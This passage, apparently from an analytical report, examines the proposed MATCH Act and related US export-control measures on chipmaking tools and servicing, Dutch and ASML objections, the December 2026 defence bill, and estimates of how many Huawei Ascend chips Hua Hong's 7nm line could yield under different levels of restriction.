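The June text would cover SMIC as a company, including all its plants, through a reference to an earlier law, but would cover only those Hua Hong plants "engaged in the production of advanced-node integrated circuits". Fab 6 would clearly be covered once it was selling 7nm chips, but Hua Hong might argue that a line making prototypes was not. Hua Hong's older plants would remain outside that part of the law, although a separate ban on the most important tools would apply almost everywhere in China. SMIC would therefore still be in a slightly worse legal position than Hua Hong.

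The June text defines servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands would need a licence to advise Fab 6 by telephone. The text also treats every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted facility. SiCarrier and AMEC could then lose foreign components, which would weaken some of the suppliers Hua Hong would turn to.

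Supporters also appeal to fairness, since American companies stopped servicing advanced Chinese plants years ago while their Dutch and Japanese competitors continued. ChinaTalk says service in China can bring in up to a quarter of a company's income.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is somewhat persuasive for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are already good. It is weaker for lithography, because China is trying to build its own scanners anyway and a shortage of customers is not what holds them back.

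The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China. JPMorgan estimated that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

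### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China. By early December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, had endorsed a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

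The MATCH Act's place in the package was less secure. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027. Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington to lobby against it.

House Republicans released the bill's text the same day. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report on the text by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes two measures on finished chips. One would cap China's purchases of certain chips at half the volume that goes to US customers. The other would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most advanced chips. The report does not mention chip tools, which fits Gallego's expectation but does not prove that the MATCH Act was left out.

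Even if the law passed in December, Hua Hong would have time to prepare. If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, the deadline for allies would fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension. The 150-day deadline in the Senate version would fall in late May. If Congress passed the June text in mid-2027, controls might not take effect until early 2028. Hua Hong could use those months to stock up on parts and order machines that Dutch and Japanese rules still allow. Both versions of the bill mention this danger.

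### What the line could do under different degrees of restriction

If foreign supply were open, because the letters had been withdrawn or were easy to avoid, the line would depend mostly on money and on how quickly Hua Hong's engineers could improve the process. A few thousand wafers a month in 2027 would be realistic, and 8a could add many more later. At 10,000 wafers a month and the earlier example's 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the two sites could make processor dies for about 3 million Ascend 950s a year. On current forecasts, Huawei would have enough high-bandwidth memory for far fewer.

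American tools are now blocked, or at least their supply is uncertain, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still provide service and sell many kinds of machine. Hua Hong could probably run the first line using existing scanners, American tools delivered before April, and Japanese and Chinese substitutes. The line would probably be delayed and have lower yields, perhaps producing the 280,000 chips a year calculated earlier for a defect density of 0.5. Expansion would also be slower because Hua Hong would have to qualify the substitutes.

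If the MATCH Act were in force and the allies complied, Hua Hong could add only Chinese machines and would have to maintain its foreign ones itself. The first line might keep running on stored parts and scanners taken from 28nm production. If only half its wafers got through each month and the defect density stayed at 0.5, Huawei would get about 140,000 chips a year, less than a tenth of its estimated 2026 output, and the number would fall as parts ran out. A large plant at 8a would have to wait for a Chinese immersion scanner that could print 7nm layers reliably.

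A full cutoff of foreign equipment and parts would also hurt SMIC, which makes advanced wafers in much larger numbers than Hua Hong. Hua Hong's small output would then be worth more to Huawei, but only if Hua Hong had already bought enough spare parts or replaced enough foreign machines to keep producing.
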